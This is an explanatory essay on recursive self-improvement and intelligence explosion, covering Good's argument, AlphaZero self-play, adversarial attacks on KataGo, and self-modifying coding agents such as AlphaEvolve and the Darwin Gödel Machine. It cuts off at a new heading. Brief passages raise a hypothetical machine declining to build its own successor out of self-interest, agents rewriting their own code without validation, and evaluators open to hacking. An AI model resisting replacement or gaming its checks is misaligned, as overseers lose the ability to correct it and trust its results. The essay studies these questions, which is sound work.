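# Would Recursive Self-Improvement Cause an Intelligence Explosion Outside Closed Games?

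## The argument from self-improvement to superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps build a more capable AI system, which then does the same. In an intelligence explosion, AI ability rises far above human level, and the rise speeds up because AI does the improving. The end point is usually called superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields.

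The idea is about sixty years old. For most of that time, nobody had a machine that could do much AI research, and people discussed the idea outside universities, as the philosopher David Chalmers complained in *The Singularity* (2010). By September 2026 economists were modelling it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues start from signs that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research and ask how strong the effect is.

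The best-known self-improving machines are programs that learned to play Go and chess better than any human by playing against themselves. But a board game has exact rules, practice takes little time or computing power, and the result is scored without error. AI research has none of these advantages in full, so the games may be a poor guide to it.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. His argument takes up a single paragraph. Spelled out, it runs:

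1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at all intellectual activities, so it can design better machines than any human can.
3. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine can do the same in its turn, and the process repeats.
5. So machine intelligence rises until it has left human intelligence far behind.

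Chalmers supplies the third step, which Good did not write out. The repetition comes from Good, who wrote in his article's abstract that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, on principles he declined to guess.

I. J. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Most of the later dispute is about whether the process keeps repeating, since each machine might improve on its designer by less than the one before. Chalmers calls the assumption that rules this out the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains would total only about 21% over the starting point, so there would be no explosion even though every machine was smarter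 than its designer.

The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers notes that for any scale on which it works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He answers that the scale has to fit ordinary judgements of what counts as much smarter. That seems right, but the thesis then rests on intuition until somebody has a reliable measure.

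Chalmers finds the thesis fairly plausible. He argues that small differences in design ability between people produce large differences in what they design. For example, Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This argument is suggestive at best, because it compares people who face the same stock of undiscovered ideas, whereas each generation of machines would face a stock that its predecessors had already drawn on.

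In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much more an AI improves when it uses an improvement in its own thinking to improve itself further. He illustrates this with *k*, a number from nuclear physics that is roughly how many new neutrons each neutron in a uranium pile produces. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first man-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. In a bomb, *k* might be about 2.3.

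He then describes three futures to match, each with a case behind it:

- **Fizzle.** Most hard problems demand exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so returns shrink quickly. People could build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it was not worth its cost.
- **Combustion.** The world economy is already full of clever agents reinvesting their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI raises the growth rate gradually.
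- **Explosion.** Human ancestors did not need exponentially more evolution for each gain in intelligence. Humans have also never been able to spend the proceeds of science on faster neurons or bigger brains, and an AI could do the equivalent.

Machines that can design machines are possible in all three futures. Good's first two steps therefore cannot tell anyone which future to expect.

### Seed AI

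Good's loop begins with a machine that already surpasses every human at everything. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, proposed starting earlier, with a "seed AI" that programmers design to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. The seed AI starts out weak, and whatever intelligence it has helps build the rest.

In Yudkowsky's paper, true recursive self-improvement begins only after an AI has achieved significant general intelligence, so being good only at improving AI is not enough. He sees a chicken-and-egg problem, because the weaker the AI is, the smaller the parts of itself it can understand. A young system would have to work on small components, using simple performance measures that its programmers supply.

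He also describes how the work might shift from the programmers to the AI. At first the AI only does what an optimizing compiler does, which is to make programs run faster without changing their design. Next it improves a few of its own components, but too few to speed up the project noticeably. Later it does a significant portion of the work, though nearly all overall progress still comes from the programmers' creativity. After that it makes the same kind of improvements as the programmers, but less well. On this scale, the AI can be heavily involved in its own development before any runaway improvement begins.

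Yudkowsky distinguishes weakly from strongly self-improving processes. In a *weakly* self-improving process, an intelligence that stays roughly constant works on a growing pile of results. His example is human culture, in which knowledge has made it easier to acquire more knowledge while the brain has changed little. In a *strongly* self-improving process, the results also improve the intelligence that produces them. He concludes that the record of human progress does not limit how slowly a seed AI might develop early on or how fast it might develop later.

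The specialist version of the argument is closer to one that Chalmers makes without using the word "intelligence". His argument requires only an ability that amplifies itself, so that having more of it brings at least proportionately more skill at building systems that have it. Programming might be such an ability. Chalmers adds that the loop could in principle start in a system far below human level overall, though he thinks it isn't obvious that such systems exist. The specialist version also needs a further assumption about other abilities, because if programming ability explodes, scientific or political ability will rise only as far as it correlates with programming ability, or as far as better programmers can build systems that have it.

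### Competing definitions

Writers disagree about what counts as RSI. Some include any technology that contributes to its own improvement, a definition that Cunningham and colleagues note could cover almost every technology since the dawn of humanity. Favaro and Clark (2026) reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Other definitions require feedback and acceleration but allow people to do part of the work. By the loosest definition, RSI has been under way since programmers began using computers to write software.

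"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Chalmers, who prefers "singularity", means Good's repeating process carried up to superintelligence, which he defines as intelligence at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. His usage doesn't require anything to become infinite, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

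The infinity comes from an old calculation about computer speed. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and suppose the designers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would happen within four years. As Chalmers says, physics rules this out as a literal forecast, though machines could still get very far before they reached a physical limit. So someone can expect machines vastly more capable than people and still deny that there will be an intelligence explosion in the economists' sense.

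### Four claims that people merge

People often conflate four claims when arguing about RSI: AI helps with AI research, AI does all of it, progress accelerates by itself, and progress reaches superintelligence quickly. Each of the first three can be true even if the next is false.

Helping with research is very different from taking it over. An AI might write most of a laboratory's code while people still choose the experiments and judge the results. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish research that AI *could* do as well as human researchers, at equal cost, from research that it actually does, because slow adoption or regulation may keep people employed even when AI could do the whole job.

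Good assumed without argument that full automation would lead to acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input slows the self-improvement loop. A laboratory staffed entirely by machines could then make less progress each year than the year before. They make a stronger claim the test of "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. If a company's AI models improve faster every year while it also buys far more chips every year, the chips may be the whole explanation. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, acceleration does not require full automation, because the feedback can in principle be strong enough while people still do some of the work.

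Accelerating growth may not lead to superintelligence. The acceleration may be slight, as when a growth rate rises from 10% a year to 11%. It may also stop, because the strength of the feedback can change as the system grows. And it may be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI systems that get rapidly better at AI research benchmarks without getting much better at the wider range of economically valuable work. Claims that superintelligence would arrive quickly also need a timescale. Chalmers says it would come "soon after" the first machine smarter than any human, by which he means within decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

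### Closed and open environments

A closed environment has fully known rules, can be simulated exactly with little compute, and gives every outcome a clear score. The definition combines five properties, and the design of a new AI model lacks each to some degree.

| Property | In Go | In the design of a new AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Known rules | A short text fixes every legal move and the end of the game | No theory fully predicts how a change in training will alter the model's abilities |
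| Exact simulation | A game on a computer is a real game of Go | Small training runs only approximate large ones |
| Cheap trials | Computers can play millions of games, and a loss costs nothing | A full-scale trial takes scarce chips and a lot of time |
| Clear score | The rules settle who won | Benchmarks grade some abilities, and people dispute what the scores mean |
| No outside interference | Only the two players act | Rivals, suppliers, customers and governments act as well |

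In an open environment, the rules are incomplete, trials are slow or expensive, success is disputed, resources are limited, and other people are acting too. Much work falls between this and a closed game. For instance, a program can check a formal mathematical proof against exact rules, but mathematicians have no such rules for deciding which theorems are worth proving.

Games were part of the argument well before any program taught itself Go. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper lists the growing strength of chess computers, along with human evolution and the historical growth in computing power, among the facts that people had offered as evidence about an intelligence explosion but interpreted differently. DeepMind later built AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which started from the rules and learned by self-play (games against themselves). This looked like a small version of Good's process. A program became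 stronger by training on its own games, in which human experts had no part, and it surpassed every human player within days.

Games also solve the measurement problem. The general argument needs a scale for comparing how smart systems are, and critics can always question that scale, but in Go the stronger player wins more games. Self-play only partly resembles RSI, though, because the program and the opponents it practises against get better at Go, while the learning procedure stays as its programmers wrote it. The program does not get better at designing Go programs.

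### The loop, and where it can weaken

Outside games, each turn of the loop starts with a developer's AI system. Researchers use it to look for better ways of training AI, or it searches for them on its own. Some of the methods found raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that a developer needs less computing power to train a model to a given level. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. The developer combines the better methods with its chips and data to train a more capable model, and the next turn starts with that model. The time one full turn takes is called the generation time.

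This loop is part of a wider one. More capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips and data to train the next model.

Several things can limit how much AI capability speeds up research. A verifier, which may be a test suite, a proof checker or a human judge, has to check whether each new idea works, and a poor verifier lets bad ideas through. AI may be able to do only some parts of research, in which case the rest has to wait for people; Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of "taste" as one possible reason. Testing ideas takes experimental compute, the computing power that laboratories use for trials before a final training run, and running the AI researchers takes computing power too.

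Research may yield smaller gains in algorithmic efficiency than it used to, because the easy discoveries have already been made. Better algorithms may not produce a more capable model if the developer runs short of training chips or good data, or if capability has a ceiling. The new model may also improve at the wrong skills. It will add little to the next round of self-improvement unless it is better at finding further algorithmic advances of many kinds.

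The last weak point in the argument is that people may choose to slow or forbid the work, or a machine may decline to build its successor. Chalmers thought such motivational obstacles were more likely than any others to prevent an explosion, although he was far from sure that they would. Good (1962) had already suggested that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better machine to replace itself. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

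## How self-play works in board games and where it stops

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google, built a series of Go-playing programs named AlphaGo. The early versions learned first from human games. One of them beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a stronger one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, released in October 2017, used no human games. DeepMind (2017) called it arguably the strongest Go player in history. Two months later, a more general version, AlphaZero, also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

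### The training loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program with two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, written **p**, and a number *v*, which estimates the result for the player about to move, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The search procedure, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network to explore how the game might continue.

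The network starts with random settings, so at first it plays random moves. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in all. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move that led there.
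2. The search gives more simulations to moves that turn out well. The share that each move receives becomes a new set of move probabilities, **π**, which is usually much better than the network's own **p**. The program picks its move from **π**.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then decide the winner, and the program records the result *z* as +1 or −1 for each position, depending on whether the player to move went on to win.
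4. Training adjusts the network so that **p** moves closer to **π**, and *v* moves closer to *z*.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games.

Inside each simulation, the program chooses the move with the highest value of *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average result that the move has had so far in the search, and *U* is a bonus for exploring:

$$U = c_{\text{puct}} \, P \, \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

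Here *P* is the probability the network gives the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N*<sub>total</sub> is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and *c*<sub>puct</sub> is a constant. The search therefore begins with moves the network rates highly. As it tries a move more often, that move's bonus shrinks and its results matter more, so the search can choose a different move from the one the network rated highest.

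Step 4 works by reducing a single number, the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network put a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is large when the network gives low probability to moves that the search simulated often. If the search splits its simulations 70 to 30 between two moves and the network had split its probability 40 to 60, the term is about 0.79. It falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the network's split is also 70 to 30. The last term penalises large values of the network's internal settings, θ, so that the network doesn't fit the quirks of particular games.

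AlphaGo Zero also had a quality check. Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and it replaced that network in generating new training games only if it won more than 55% of the 400. AlphaZero dropped this check and always used the latest network. It still learned, so the loop evidently did not depend on the check.

### Games, hours and match results

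AlphaZero's designers removed some features that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, which isn't true in chess. AlphaZero also had to allow for draws. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) otherwise used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, as they report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the rewards its own actions bring, which here are wins, draws and losses.

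| Program and game | Games of self-play | Training time | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, Go | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
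| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on knowledge people had written into them. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported longer matches with more thinking time in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. The Go training for this version took 13 days instead of 34 hours.

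Training for chess and shogi took more computing than the hours suggest. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games, so nine hours of chess training took 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on one chip. Together, the chips finished roughly 1,360 games per second.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a game program could be both general and strong. Only the training method was general, though. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

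### Why the loop works

Search reliably improves the network's choices. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero network, playing its preferred move without any search, had an Elo rating of 3,055. With search, the same network reached 5,185. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of the time. So at every stage of training, the program could use search to find much better moves than the network would choose alone, then train the network to choose them without search. The next search started from that stronger network.

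The search can be trusted because the program has the exact rules, so the moves it simulates lead to the same position they would in a real game. Even a random network gets correct information near the end of a game, because some simulations reach a finished position and the rules score it. As the network learns to judge late positions, searches from slightly earlier positions become more accurate, and the network then learns to judge those too, working back towards the opening.

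The results also correct the estimates. If a network overrates some kind of position, the games that follow tend to end in losses, and training lowers the estimate without a person having to grade anything.

Finally, self-play automatically keeps the opponent about as strong as the learner. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game and learns little about which moves were better. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) met this problem in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* when they trained new programs from scratch against KataGo, a very strong Go program. They had to start with early, weak versions of KataGo and bring in stronger ones as the learner's win rate rose.

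AlphaGo Zero learned to play differently from humans. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. It later rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human players learn early, only much later in training. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human expert games. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

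### What the loop left to people

Self-play improved the player but not its learning method. DeepMind's researchers wrote the search procedure and the loss function, chose the size of the network, and took its basic design from work on image recognition. They also supplied the rules and a scoring system suited to computers. They set up an automatic optimiser to tune the search and ran it again for the 40-day version, using the network from the 3-day run. This was a small step towards a program that improves its own learning, but people decided what the optimiser could change.

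The omission matters because much of the progress came from changes to the method that self-play could not have produced. Silver and colleagues compared the new network design with AlphaGo Lee's by training both on the same fixed set of games. Switching to a residual network, a more modern type, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the separate move and evaluation networks into one added about 600 more.

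KataGo's developers made further improvements of this kind. According to Wang and colleagues, these made training several orders of magnitude more efficient than in earlier systems such as ELF OpenGo, a superhuman Go program. Each improvement made the self-play loop faster, but it was people who found them, whereas in RSI the program would have found them itself.

### How strength grows with computing power

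A loop that only makes a player stronger might still accelerate if each gain made the next one easier. The clearest measurements come from Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones (2021) chose Hex for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* because its rules are simple and the board can be any size. An existing program, MoHex, also plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so he could measure how far his programs were from perfect play.

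Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied the network size and the length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each pair of snapshots for the same board size then played 1,024 games. On every board, the programs stayed near random play until they had used a minimum amount of computing, then improved steadily, and finally levelled off.

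On the steady part of the curve, the best programs gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, so a player needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two-thirds of the games. If a laboratory trains one program on a fixed number of chips, and the program stays on this part of the curve, it gains about 500 points between the first day and the tenth, then takes until the hundredth day to gain another 500.

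This looks like a strong case of diminishing returns partly because Elo is a logarithmic scale, which fits David Chalmers's objection about rescaling intelligence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points to another measure, Bradley–Terry strength, on which a player with twice the strength has two-to-one odds of winning. On this scale, strength in Hex rises roughly in proportion to compute, with no slowdown in the middle of the curve. Progress still doesn't accelerate when the supply of compute is constant. It would accelerate only if playing better gave the program more chips or a more efficient way to learn, which doesn't happen in Hex.

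Improvement levelled off for two reasons. Each program stopped improving at a point that depended on the size of its network, and bigger networks could go further. But no network could do better than perfect play. On a 9×9 board, Jones's method reached perfect play in just under three hours on a single gaming graphics card. Adding one row and one column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9×9 board required over 100,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. Go on its full 19×19 board is far too complex for anyone to know what perfect play looks like, so AlphaGo Zero may have stopped well short of it. Its network was probably one reason it stopped improving, since at the end of training the search still found much better moves than the network could alone.

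Jones also looked for "spikes", sudden jumps in performance that might mark the discovery of a key insight. He found none, though he cautioned that this might be specific to Hex. He found that compute used in training could replace compute used during play. With ten times as much training compute, a program needed about one-fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same strength.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* cites similar curves for two simpler board games, Connect Four and Pentago. Ratings from games among similar programs can mislead, because the programs might all share the same faults. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) therefore includes a check with ratings taken only from games that involve solvers, which calculate good moves and have learned nothing from self-play. With these ratings, strength rose with network size at almost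 the same rate.

### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

Such checks measure average strength, but a program with a very high average can still have a serious weakness. Wang and colleagues looked for one in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It learned by AlphaZero-style self-play, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor.

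The attacking programs, or adversaries, trained by playing a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. An adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies when searching for a move. It had no other advantage, and could only place stones or pass like any player. The experiment tested whether a program could beat KataGo without being good at Go.

The first adversary did this with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game then ended with the adversary ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained with. This was arguably a technicality. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

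The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected program and found a more serious weakness. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 test games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and human amateurs could beat the adversary.

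A team member who was a strong Go player studied the games and learned to use the trick himself. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people used the same idea to beat several other leading programs, which shared the weakness.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the trick was already under way. The existing adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that searched only lightly. After the adversary trained further, it won 47% of games against the same network searching about 4,000 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new adversary that beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, which had trained against ring positions for much longer.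 It won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, using a different trick that led KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones. This attack was less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

Idealised versions of self-play would close such holes, because they converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real training covers only a tiny fraction of possible positions, and KataGo chose both sides' moves. If both sides misjudge large rings in the same way, neither has much reason to attack one, and the mistake rarely loses a game. The rules give every game the correct score, but this can't correct the mistake if the games that would expose it aren't played.

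The results also qualify the idea that Go has a simple measure of who is better. Under Elo, if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. But the adversary beat KataGo, KataGo beat professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. KataGo is still superhuman against ordinary opponents, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training against attacks might make it impractical to exploit. Exposing the weakness, however, took a separate program with a different goal.

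### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about whether one AI project could rapidly overtake the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky calls "FOOM". Hanson expected AI to advance through many specialised tools and a large stock of knowledge, spread over many firms. Yudkowsky expected a few improvements in basic design to matter far more.

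Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the program as evidence for his side of that debate. DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and the program got better. It was also simpler than its predecessors and did not need parts from a wide market of specialised suppliers. In about two years, computer Go had gone from well below professional level to far above it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not improving its own design, but he thought this made the speed more striking: "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

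He also anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system, and pointed out that people had the same rules and could practise too, yet took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He wrote that anyone who thought AI would be held back outside Go because facts about the world are hard to learn should state that openly as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson answered that Go was too narrow a task to settle the matter, which for him was whether one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as an impressive addition to the simple, general tools that already beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. But most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of any AI with broad abilities. He agreed that design can matter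 a lot within a single simple tool, and conceded that neither view could easily be proved wrong.

The training results support Yudkowsky's view of human knowledge, at least for Go. The network that learned from experts lost to the one that didn't. The two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points, which is the kind of large gain from a small change that he had in mind. AlphaZero then strengthened his case, because almost the same program worked in three games whose best programs had needed years of specialised work. But DeepMind discarded only knowledge of Go. It kept decades of accumulated knowledge about search, neural networks and chips, much of it from other researchers.

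His comparison between three days and several centuries is weaker than it looks. Silver and colleagues write that human Go knowledge came from millions of games, and AlphaGo Zero also played millions. Playing its 4.9 million games one at a time, at an hour each, would have taken about 560 years. Most of the difference in calendar time came from playing nearly 19 games per second, which is possible only because a computer can run a perfect copy of Go. An AI that had to wait for a factory or a clinical trial to return each result would lose that advantage, however fast it could think. It might compensate by learning more from each result, but AlphaGo Zero is no evidence of that, since it played far more games than any human professional does.

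Hanson's reply fits this mechanism well, because every part of the loop relied on something that Go supplies and an economy does not. But it proves less than he wanted, since a method's success on a narrow task doesn't show that broad tasks need a complicated mixture of tools. Someone could accept everything he wrote about Go and still expect a simple design to work elsewhere, if people found another source of practice and feedback.

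In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that single innovations that greatly improve a system's performance were among the evidence that could change his mind. AlphaGo Zero had some of these innovations, but they improved a system that played Go, and his argument was about systems that could do most of the work in an economy.

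## Self-improvement outside games: code, mathematics and tasks with no score

In Go, the rules are the verifier, and a program can use them to score every game correctly with almost no computation. A self-improvement loop for software or science needs a different verifier, such as a test suite or a human judge.

A self-improvement loop keeps the changes its verifier accepts and builds on them. Later versions inherit any useless change the verifier accepts, and the loop loses any good idea it rejects. How much work checking takes also matters, because most new ideas fail and a person or program still has to check each one. Tasks differ widely in how accurately results can be checked and how much work that takes.

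| Task | What checks the result | Typical time for a check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program tests every step against exact logical rules | Seconds to minutes | The theorem may not express what the mathematician meant |
| Code with tests | A computer runs the code on chosen inputs | Seconds to hours | The tests may leave out the inputs that cause a failure |
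| Short training experiment | A small trained model gets a score on text it has not seen | Minutes to hours | The change may help only small models or short training runs |
| Research judgement | Experts read the work | Hours to days | Experts disagree, and a mistake may take years to surface |
| Business or policy decision | People watch what happens | Months to years | Nobody can see where the other choice would have led |

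Writing proofs, writing tested code and running short training experiments are usually well-specified tasks, meaning that a program, or a person using a written standard, can grade the result. Most decisions in business and politics are not well specified. People can sometimes make a vague task well-specified by choosing a number as a proxy for success. AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine, Absolute Zero and autoresearch, four systems from 2025 and 2026, all depend on such a number.

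### Faster code for training AI

Google DeepMind, as DeepMind is now called, built AlphaEvolve to search for better computer programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an evolutionary search in which large language models, which generate text and code, propose the mutations:

1. A user describes a problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that runs any candidate and returns a score.
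2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
3. Two of Google's Gemini models suggest changes. The faster one produces many ideas, and the more capable one produces fewer but better ideas.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. The new programs go into a database with their scores, and the next prompt draws on them.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a short piece of code that repeats a basic operation many times. This kernel multiplied large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini also proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, so the gain went back into the system that produced it. This makes AlphaEvolve a real but weak case of RSI.

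Those two percentages imply that the kernel took up roughly 5% of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have shortened training by only about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when AI speeds up one part of a process, the parts it can't speed up take a growing share of the remaining time. Some parts also have little room for improvement, since a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can at best double its speed. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. They also expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

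AlphaEvolve also discovered a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. In mathematics, Google DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method dating from 1969. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to help design its next AI chips. All these figures come from the company itself.

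People chose every one of these goals, and turning a goal into an evaluator can be hard work. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which builds on an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, lists manually designing an "unhackable evaluator" among the preparations. Google DeepMind writes that most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how experts worked with AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. The difference probably depends on whether the goal has an obvious quantity to count, such as the number of spheres a mathematician can pack into a space.

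### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their system improves a coding agent, which is a language model combined with ordinary software that lets it read, write and run code. The language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stays the same throughout. Only the software around it changes:

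1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of coding problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten problems, to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt a further 140.
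5. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The test problems came from SWE-bench, which requires changes to real Python projects. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. A separate run used Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, and raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better tools for editing files and learned to try several solutions and have a model choose the best.

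Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements made the agents better at improving themselves. In a control experiment, the original agent wrote every modification, so the agent making the changes never improved. Scores rose in the early rounds, but the gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. The difference is good evidence of feedback but not of acceleration, which would require each round to bring larger gains than the last or to take less time.

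The improvements were also fairly general. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, without having trained on that benchmark.

The design relies on the fact that rewriting a coding agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at rewriting itself. An agent that evolved to write better poetry would have no such advantage. Researchers picked the benchmarks, and the agents could not change how the archive worked or how the system chose parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. In all such systems, though, an agent built around a frozen model can improve only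 as far as better software around that model allows.

Self-modification can do harm without a reliable check. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes agents that rewrote the software around themselves after reading records of 60 earlier runs, with no step to validate the edits. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ended up 9.23 points below its starting version, mainly because it had let the software delete most of the history of the task it was working on. Over three further rounds, it cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. More capable models gained more from the same procedure. An accelerating loop would need that relationship, but a comparison of a few existing models does not show that such a loop occurs.

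### A model that sets its own exercises

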